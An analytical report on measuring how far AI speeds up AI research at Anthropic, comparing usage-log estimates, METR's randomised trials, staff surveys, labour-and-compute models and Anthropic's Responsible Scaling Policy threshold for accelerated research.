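Suppose an experiment takes ten working days from idea to decision, and AI makes the coding five times as fast:

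| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 3 days | 0.6 days |
| Running it on the company's chips | 4 days | 4 days |
| Interpreting the result | 1 day | 1 day |
| Waiting for colleagues to review it and decide | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 10 days | 7.6 days |

The researcher's own work falls from 4 days to 1.6, so it goes 2.5 times as fast. But the decision comes only 1.3 times as fast, because most of the ten days were spent waiting.

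The researcher could start other experiments during the wait. Output is then limited by the step that can handle the fewest experiments. Suppose a team can write code for 10 experiments a week, its chips can run 12, and senior colleagues can review 15. The team completes 10 a week. If AI lets the team write code for 50, it completes 12, a gain of 20%. Even faster coding would add nothing, because the chips can run only 12. With twice as many chips, the team would complete 15, the most that senior colleagues can review.

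Real teams can partly get around this by using the coding time they save to make experiments run more efficiently, or to catch bugs before a faulty run wastes time on the chips. Still, as Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, labour and computing power limit each other, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and chips are of little use without ideas worth testing.

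Somebody also has to choose which 12 experiments should get the chips. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the execution of engineering work more than research judgment. If that is still true, AI has helped more with preparing experiments than with picking good ones.

When a project needs its different kinds of work in fixed proportions (an elasticity of substitution of zero), there is a simple upper limit:

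maximum speedup = 1 ÷ share of the work that AI does not speed up

If half the work is not sped up, output can at most double. The first few improvements in coding speed provide most of the gain:

| Speedup on half the work | Speedup overall |
|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x |
| 5x | 1.67x |
| 10x | 1.82x |
| 100x | 1.98x |
| Unlimited | 2x |

Software development already has a large gap between activity and results. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

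Coding activity rose by up to 180%, to 2.8 times its old level, while releases rose to 1.3 times theirs. If time shares stayed constant, these numbers would be consistent with coding being about a quarter of the work behind a release, since 2.8^0.25 = 1.29. Alternatively, much of the additional activity may have produced little of use. The comparison is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and each release may now contain more improvements. But anyone who used coding activity to measure output would have badly overestimated the rise in releases.

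### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa used the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor at Anthropic to estimate researchers' output. If researchers spend half their time on coding no matter how fast it gets, AI speeds up nothing else, and a line of code is worth as much as before, their output is 8^0.5, or 2.83, times what it was.

The exponent, the share of time spent coding, is a rough guess. Kwa chose 50% because it was about the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. The choice affects the result a lot. The same calculation gives 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time, 2.3 if it took 40%, and 3.5 if it took 60%.

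The elasticity of substitution matters much less, so Kwa prefers to start from code output rather than coding speed. The next table compares Kwa's results with what the same formula gives if all we know is that coding has become eight times as fast.

| Elasticity | Researcher output if coding is 8 times as fast | Researcher output if people merge 8 times as much code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0x | 2.6x |
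| 0.5 | 2.2x | 2.8x |
| 1 | 2.8x | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.5x | 2.9x |
| 3 | 5.7x | 3.1x |

The amount of code researchers produce partly reflects how they have chosen to divide their time, and so how useful they find more code. A time savings factor from a usage log measures coding speed, which doesn't reflect those choices, so it doesn't narrow the wide range in the middle column.

The range is narrow partly by luck. A higher elasticity makes a coding speedup more valuable, but it also means that a smaller speedup can explain the observed rise in code output. These two effects cancel out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of e, the base of natural logarithms), which happens to be close to 8. If code output had risen 30-fold, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give estimates from 3.5 to 8.5. Kwa's simple extrapolation already puts the increase above tenfold by the end of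 June 2026, so the method may become less reliable as people merge more code.

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to rule out fixed proportions. If every piece of research needed equal amounts of coding and other work, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, even if writing it took no time. With an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold rise would require coding to be about 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of researchers' time. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

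A sceptic who is confident that code can't replace thinking or waiting for experiments could instead take the eightfold rise as a sign that people are writing a lot of code they don't need. The amount of merged code doesn't show which view is right.

### How the gain could be less than double

If coding took half of researchers' time, their output less than doubles once less than half of the new code is as useful as the old, since 4^0.5 = 2. Kwa considers three ways this could happen.

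The new code may be wordier than the old. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines with it (95% interval). Dividing the eightfold rise in code by these two numbers leads to an estimate of researcher output between 1.8 and 2.6 times the old level. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by much more than a factor of two. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, and later models don't seem much wordier, so wordiness probably explains little of the growth since then.

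Much of the code may also be barely useful. If half the merged lines are worth only a tenth as much as ordinary code, eight times as many lines are worth only 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 times as much as before, and researcher output is 2.1 times its earlier level.

To allow for this, Kwa built a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold rise implies that they now write low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Researcher output is then 2.5 times the old level, and it stays between 2.3 and 2.7 times if low-stakes code used to take anywhere from 30% to 90% of coding time.

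Finally, researchers may write code even when it isn't the best use of their time, because it is convenient or enjoyable, or because of company policy. A company that treats merged code as a sign of productivity would give them another reason to do so. Kwa expects this error to grow as AI makes coding faster.

These problems can add up even when each is small. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, suggested that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Those adjustments leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code and about 1.6 times the researcher output. Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

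Rush also questions which people the average covers. Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. The eightfold figure is a mean, so a few very productive people could account for much of the rise. If product teams wrote most of the new code, the average would overstate the gain to research.

However, Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code makes the estimate too low. If AI also makes the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, researcher output rises from 2.8 to 3.2 times its level without AI. Kwa therefore still thinks a gain of less than double is unlikely, although moderate versions of Rush's corrections would be enough to bring the gain below that.

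### Adding computing power

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a simple model to get from researchers' output to the pace of research:

research speedup = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the factor by which everyone at the company works faster, at everything they do. Compute is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. Doubling both makes research go twice as fast, while doubling only labour makes it go 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. To double the pace through labour alone, a company would need a labour factor of 2^(1 ÷ 0.55), or about 3.5.

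The model has the same form as the formula for constant time shares, with labour and compute in place of two kinds of task. It therefore assumes that more labour can partly make up for a shortage of compute. Greenblatt thinks this is about right for increases of less than 30-fold. If labour and compute were poorer substitutes, the company would need a bigger gain in labour, and beyond some point no gain in labour would be enough.

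Greenblatt guessed the exponents and also considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. The next table applies all three labour exponents to Kwa's 2.83.

| Exponent on labour | Research speedup if labour is 2.83x | Labour needed to double the pace of research | Labour needed to double overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

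Overall AI progress is harder to double because part of it comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't directly speed up. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs. To double the total, a company has to improve its algorithms 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. This requires a labour factor of 5.3.

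Cotra reaches a similar figure with slightly different assumptions. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, so researchers' labour would have to be 4 to 9 times as fast.

Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Companies normally offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips each year. At twice the pace, the remaining ideas get harder twice as quickly, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the company might need a labour gain of a factor of about 10, but considers this number very uncertain.

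Anthropic's published estimate was higher. In April, it wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing. If that gain was the 4x from its staff survey, doubling progress would take a gain of about 40x. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this, and the model gives a more than fivefold rise in overall progress for a labour factor of 40, although 40 is outside the range in which Greenblatt trusts it. A likely explanation is that the 4x in the survey did not mean that staff were working four times as fast at everything.

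The same mistake is easy to make with a log-based estimate. If a log shows a time savings factor of 5 on a quarter of someone's week, entering 5 as the labour factor would give a research speedup of 2.4. The labour factor should be the speedup for the person's whole week, after corrections for new work, checking and repair.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It took effect on 8 July and was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research:

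- Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress has dramatically accelerated, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

Anthropic considers an acceleration dramatic only if it observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. The new rate must also be twice the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

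Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, a baseline year combines three times as much computing power with algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain. If computing power only triples in the faster year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three baseline years of algorithmic progress. In Greenblatt's model, that requires a labour factor of about 7.4.

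This is well above the 3.5x at which Kwa expects Anthropic to reach the threshold. At 3.5x, only the pace of research doubles, while the threshold also covers progress from larger training runs.

A time-savings estimate can't show whether Anthropic has met the threshold, because usage logs contain no information about how fast the models are improving. Even an accurate estimate of the research speedup would not be enough, because Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count AI making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been if the overall pace is constant or slowing. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that the pace of progress would have halved without AI, and AI doubles that reduced pace. The research speedup is 2, but Anthropic is improving its models no faster than before, so it has not met the threshold.

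Log-based estimates are more useful for judging the cause of an acceleration measured another way, such as the rough doubling METR found at Anthropic. If corrected logs showed a labour factor of 1.25, Greenblatt's model would give only about 9% faster overall progress, so something else would have to explain most of a doubling. A labour factor between 5 and 10 would make AI a plausible main cause. A low estimate would be stronger evidence than a high one, because most of the known errors in log-based estimates make the savings look too large. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because the logs may miss agents that run without a person, or an idea from AI that saves little time but greatly improves a model.

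The threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Logs of past work can't confirm or refute such a forecast, though a rising trend in corrected time savings would offer it some support.

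### When bottlenecks ease

The calculations so far assume that AI speeds up some kinds of work and has no effect on the rest. But AI is taking on more kinds of research work, and a small improvement in the slowest step can matter more than a large one elsewhere. If coding is half of the work and AI makes it ten times as fast, the fixed-proportions formula gives a speedup of 1.8. Making coding instantaneous would raise this only to 2. If coding stayed ten times as fast and AI also made the other half of the work twice as fast, the speedup would rise to 3.3.

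This also means progress could accelerate suddenly. A company might gain little from AI for years because people still have to interpret every result, then gain a lot within months once AI can interpret results too. An estimate that assumes the previous year's bottleneck still holds would miss the change.

Firms can also reorganise their work. The team that can review only 15 experiments a week could let AI check routine results and reserve its senior staff for surprising or expensive ones. Reorganising takes time, so the rise in releases that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found may be small partly because some companies had adopted AI tools but had not yet changed how they plan, review and release software. Companies may also have had too few good ideas for new products, in which case better review would not help much.

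Companies can also buy more chips. Tadepalli argues that they have a strong incentive to do so once AI makes their researchers faster. In Greenblatt's model, if labour speeds up by a factor of 4, each additional chip adds about twice as much progress as before. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year if ideas didn't get harder to find. If experiment compute grew eightfold in two years while labour sped up by a factor of 3.5, research would go about five times as fast. A factor of 2 would come from AI's effect on labour, and the rest would come from the chips. People disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from computing power.

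Lorica reports that METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns. This is evidence against a hard limit close to the current pace, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Research could also keep accelerating while bottlenecks reduce the gain, with much of the time AI saves lost to waiting.

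### The example week with the same computing power

In the first reading of the logs, the engineer's speedup for the week was 1.25 after allowing for checking and repair and giving the new work no value. If every researcher at the company has the same speedup and the company's computing power for experiments doesn't change, research goes 1.25^0.55 = 1.13 times as fast under Greenblatt's model.

With an exponent of 0.3 on labour, the gain would be 7%, and with 0.7 it would be 17%. The value of the new work makes a bigger difference. If it was worth the full time it would have taken without AI, the engineer's speedup is 1.88 and research goes about 40% faster. If it was worth nothing and all the earlier corrections are applied, the speedup is only 1.03 and research goes hardly any faster.

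If the company also had 25% more computing power for experiments, research would go 25% faster instead of 13%, but nearly half of that gain would come from the extra computing power.

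## Comparing the estimate with experiments, surveys and measured progress

METR's transcript study estimated that a coding agent made staff about 1.5 to 13 times as fast, while METR's first randomised trial found that AI made developers slower. The studies covered different people, tasks and AI models, so their results may not conflict. Surveys and measures of overall progress complicate the comparison further because they track other quantities.

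### Different answers for the same week

The example week shows how widely correct figures can differ. In the first reading of the logs, the engineer spent 15 of the week's 40 hours, including checking and repair, on tasks that would have taken 50 hours without AI.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster did AI make the logged tasks? | 3.3x |
| How much longer would the whole week's output have taken without AI? | 1.88x |
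| How much more value did the engineer produce, if the new work was worth nothing? | 1.25x |
| How much faster does research go, if all researchers gain that much value and computing power stays the same? | 1.13x |

A usage log gives a figure like the 3.3. Survey questions about speed usually measure something like the 1.88, and questions about value measure something like the 1.25. Measures of overall progress come closest to the 1.13. A trial's result depends on which tasks people enter. It would be near 3.3 if the engineer entered only the kind of work they now do with AI, and lower if they entered other work too.

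A gap between a log-based estimate and another measure is a sign of error only if it remains after both are converted to the same quantity, for the same people and period.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, then compared the average times. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

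A 20% cut in time corresponds to a time savings factor of 1.25, but the measured factor was 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84. The developers' impression was therefore about 1.5 times the measured factor.

The 19% figure is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the models it was measured with are now several generations old. The gap between what people believed and what was measured remains more relevant, because researchers still rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

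The trial also measures something slightly different from a log, because developers listed their tasks before knowing whether they could use AI for them. METR thinks the resulting mix of tasks was probably somewhere between what developers would have done before AI and what they would do with AI always available.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February but judged them an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

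| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. The larger problem is that developers left out of the trial the tasks where AI helps most. One said they avoided entering tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand, because they dreaded doing them without AI.

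Suppose a developer has nine ordinary tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.6 hours with AI, plus one long task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 16.4 hours with AI, a speedup of 2.3 times. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured speedup is 1.25 times.

Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline. Others joined but were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

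Agents also made it harder to record time. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long the original task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, so their times with and without AI were for work of different quality.

METR thinks that the true speedup was probably larger than the trial found, and that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

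Self-selection therefore biases the results of trials and logs in opposite directions, because logs contain too many of the tasks where AI helps most and trials contain too few. For one group of developers in one period, the average effect across all their tasks could well lie between the two results if the other errors are small.

One alternative is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant does everything with AI or everything without it. Nobody could then keep a favourite task out of the experiment, but even more people might refuse to take part. The estimate would also be less precise, because it would come from comparing a few dozen people instead of hundreds of tasks.

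### Comparing two models on one task

METR has since run a pilot experiment in which every participant had AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes how researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data).

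Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

This design removes two of the problems with the earlier trial, because participants can't choose their tasks and nobody has to work without AI. Counting only active human time also matches how log-based estimates define assisted time.

However, the 1.8 compares Fable 5 with an older model, Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much faster people are than they would be without AI. The total speedup from Fable 5 would be about 2.7 if Opus 4.6 had already made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, or 1.8 if Opus 4.6 had made no difference, and the pilot's results don't show which is the case.

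The choice of task also matters, because an agent can time a script after every change and keep whatever works, but it can't do that when choosing a research direction. People who finish in half the time may not achieve twice as much in a full day. If the easy improvements run out after four hours, the Fable 5 users might end the day with a script only slightly faster than everyone else's.

### What Anthropic's staff report

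A survey can cover far more work than a trial for much less money. In the August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and were on average 50% more productive because of it. For a year earlier, they reported using it in 28% of their work, with a 20% productivity gain.

If staff used Claude for 60% of their hours and the other 40% were unaffected, an overall productivity gain of 50% implies a time savings factor of roughly 1.8 for the work they did with Claude (solving 0.4 + 0.6 × f = 1.5 for f). With the factor of 5 from Anthropic's chat study, they would have been 0.4 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 times as productive.

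This doesn't prove that the chat estimate is too high. The respondents mostly wrote code, while the chat study used conversations from the public, and "60% of their work" may not mean 60% of their hours. Respondents may also have thought about value when they answered, and they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Still, the difference is large and in the direction we would expect if logs miss some of the human effort.

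Anthropic points out that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, which roughly fits the 50%. The count doesn't depend on people's impressions, but it would also rise if engineers merged smaller changes.

Responses varied widely around the average. About 14% of respondents said Claude had more than doubled their productivity. Others spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug its code or work out what it did. Anthropic couldn't tell what people did with the time they saved.

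Later self-reports are higher. In a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, Hjalmar Wijk noted that Anthropic's heaviest users reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean of more than 3x from Claude Opus 4.5, but he suspected that the numbers were inflated. According to METR, that survey had fewer than 20 respondents. In a group this small, one person can change the mean a great deal. For example, if 17 people answer 2x and one answers 20x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3x.

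The 4x figure for Mythos Preview came from a larger group, in a poll of 130 people on the company's internal Slack. Redwood Research has asked Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people spent answering it. The wording matters because, in the labour and compute model, staff who worked four times as fast at everything would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement at the time that AI was well short of doubling the pace.

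Surveys can also be misleading when a company uses them to argue that AI is not yet dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) concluded in a May review that the survey was weak evidence for this because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a survey of fewer than 20 people because each answer is more than 5% of the total.

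METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from those models was very low, because of other evidence such as its own tests. But it criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it can replace researchers. A survey only about full replacement would not measure that acceleration.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR designed its own survey to separate speed from value. Of the 349 respondents, 129 were academics or PhD students, 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers and 48 were founders or managers. The respondents' median answers were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value.

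One of the value questions also asked about other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. In METR's first trial, which took place at roughly the time the March 2025 figure covers, developers took longer with AI. The people and the quantities measured differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the trial is a reason for caution about the 1.3x.

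The sample is also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and contacts. Half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. People who find AI useful may have been more willing to fill in a long survey about it.

METR looked closely at seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described abilities that didn't match what METR knows about agents. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

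METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or it may have made them too low. Their work may also be harder for AI to speed up. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that what people have read about AI and productivity could affect their answers.

As another check, METR asked people how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median was 29% of their salary. That is consistent with a substantial benefit, but METR considers the evidence weak. Employers receive most of the value of faster work, so an employee might pay little to keep a tool that is worth a lot to the company. METR also had Claude estimate the salaries.

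If METR's respondents overestimated their speed by the same ratio as the developers in the 2025 trial, the true median would be about 2x instead of 3x. Nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to different people using much better tools. Published surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI probably explains some of the difference.

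### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's assessment of Anthropic starts from how fast the company's models are improving, and compares the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. This method doesn't require an estimate of how long anything would have taken without AI.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR considers its overall estimate of a doubling very uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

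Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos, without a lasting change in pace.

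Twice as many points a year means twice as much progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. The index may also provide little evidence about messier work, because most of the tasks have clear answers.

Anthropic's internal estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than 2x. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2x. The company suspected that this was too high rather than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

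Outsiders can check only part of METR's case because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with access to it might not reach the same conclusion.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, and METR is right to credit AI with about 80% of the acceleration, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Without AI's contribution, progress would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before. The material Anthropic redacted includes the reasons for the 80% figure.

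Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method can therefore speed up progress even if researchers work no faster. METR thinks these other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now.

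Tadepalli argues that METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers speed up will also give them more chips, ideally in proportion. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for experiments, which is separate from the compute used to train the final models.

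The labour and compute model has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, so labour accounts for 55% of the joint effect if both grow by the same factor. Splitting METR's 80% in this proportion gives 44% for AI's direct effect on labour and 36% for the additional chips. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below 50%.

In this model, growing labour and computing power in proportion is the best choice only if each additional chip costs the same as the last. Chips are scarce, and a company may have to take them from training or from paying customers. Suppose the cost of the next chip rises 2.5-fold every time the company doubles its research computing power. With four times as much labour, the company would then do best to expand computing power by only about 50%, and labour would account for about 80% of the joint effect instead of 55%.

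Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes the opposite, that growth in labour has accelerated and growth in computing power has not. Davidson therefore takes the doubling as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would stop faster labour growth from having much effect. If Tadepalli is right about the chips, the doubling is much weaker evidence against that view, because the effect of a shortage may never have been tested.

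What the doubling implies about researchers depends heavily on which assumption is right. Under Greenblatt's division of progress between better algorithms and larger training runs, research must go about 2.1 times as fast to account for AI's part of the acceleration. Researchers would have to be about 3.8 times as productive if labour alone produced that speedup, but only 2.1 times as productive if research computing power also grew to 2.1 times what it would otherwise have been.

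Cotra roughly estimates the necessary gain in labour at 10x and notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12x or so that Anthropic staff informally report. The match is weak support, since the estimate is very uncertain and nobody has measured how far such self-reports exceed the true gain.

Whether AI or computing power deserves the credit may be partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic assigned more chips to experiments only because AI had given its researchers more to test, AI was also an indirect cause of the part credited to computing power. The distinction matters more for policy. Tadepalli argues that a large role for computing power strengthens the case for regulations that restrict it.

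Better records could settle much of this dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. If a company published its research computing power every quarter, outsiders could see whether that computing power had grown faster since the acceleration began.

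### Testing a log-based estimate against a trial

No one appears to have published a test of a log-based estimate against a randomised trial on the same people. Anthropic compared its judge with recorded times for software tickets, METR compared its judge with staff members' guesses, and Cognition compared its judge with users' recollections. None of these checks covers the whole calculation, from the log to the time savings factor.

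METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that measured the same quantity in the same people by both survey and experiment. The developers' estimates in that trial were about 1.5 times too high.

A similar test for logs would need little beyond an ordinary trial. Researchers would randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, keep the agent transcripts for the tasks done with AI, and calculate the log-based estimate without looking at the trial's result. Here is an invented outcome:

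| | Trial | Log-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without AI | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Average time with AI | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Time savings factor | 1.33 | 3 |

The log-based factor in the table is 2.25 times too high because the judge overestimated the time without AI by a factor of 1.5 and the logs missed an hour of human work per task. Researchers could correct each error separately in logs from similar work. They could also give the judge the finished code from the tasks done by hand, where the true time is known, to see for which kinds of task its estimates are wrong.

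To make such a test possible, developers would need to record:

- a description of each task, written before anyone decides whether to use AI for it
- whether the random assignment allowed AI, and whether the person followed it
- when the person started and stopped, including any switch to other work while an agent was running
- which transcripts and pull requests belong to the task
- tasks that people withheld or abandoned, and why
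- how long colleagues later spent on review and repair

A company could do this for only part of its work, for example by randomly assigning one task in twenty to be done by hand and paying people extra for the inconvenience. Choosing only short tasks would cost less, but it would leave the estimates untested for long tasks, which contribute most to the total hours.

If staff refuse to work without AI, the company could randomise between an older and a newer model, as METR did in its pilot. The ratio between the two groups should then be the same in the logs as in the experiment. When both groups reach the same result, the judge's estimate of the unassisted time should be the same for both. If the estimate is higher for the newer model because its code is longer, part of the apparent improvement between models is an error.

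### The results side by side

The table includes the two main log-based estimates for comparison. Its factors measure different quantities, so a larger factor doesn't necessarily mean that AI was more useful.

| Source | Quantity measured | Result | Main bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chat study | Time on tasks people brought to Claude | 80% less time, or 5x as fast | Too high: selected tasks and unseen human work |
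| METR's transcript study | Time on tasks done with a coding agent | 1.5x to 13x as fast | Too high: selected tasks and long estimates by the judge |
| METR's early-2025 trial | Time on developers' own tasks, with and without AI | 19% more time | Old models and only 16 developers |
| METR's follow-up trial | The same | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones | Too low: developers withheld tasks where AI helps most |
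| METR's fixed-task pilot | Time to reach the same result with a newer model | 1.8x as fast as with the older model | One easily scored task and no comparison with working by hand |
| Anthropic's 2025 staff survey | Staff members' view of their own productivity | 50% higher | Probably too high: self-assessment |
| Anthropic's Mythos poll | Productivity, with the exact meaning unclear | 4x | Unpublished wording and self-assessment |
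| METR's survey | Workers' view of their speed and value | 3x for speed, 1.4x to 2x for value | Probably too high: self-assessment and few responses |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Pace of model improvement on well-defined tasks | About 2x, plausibly 1.3x to 3x | Depends on benchmarks, and most key evidence is redacted |
| The same assessment | Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | A judgment that outsiders can't check |
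| Tadepalli's reanalysis | The same share, after allowing for research computing power | Below 50% | Assumes that computing power grew in step with labour |
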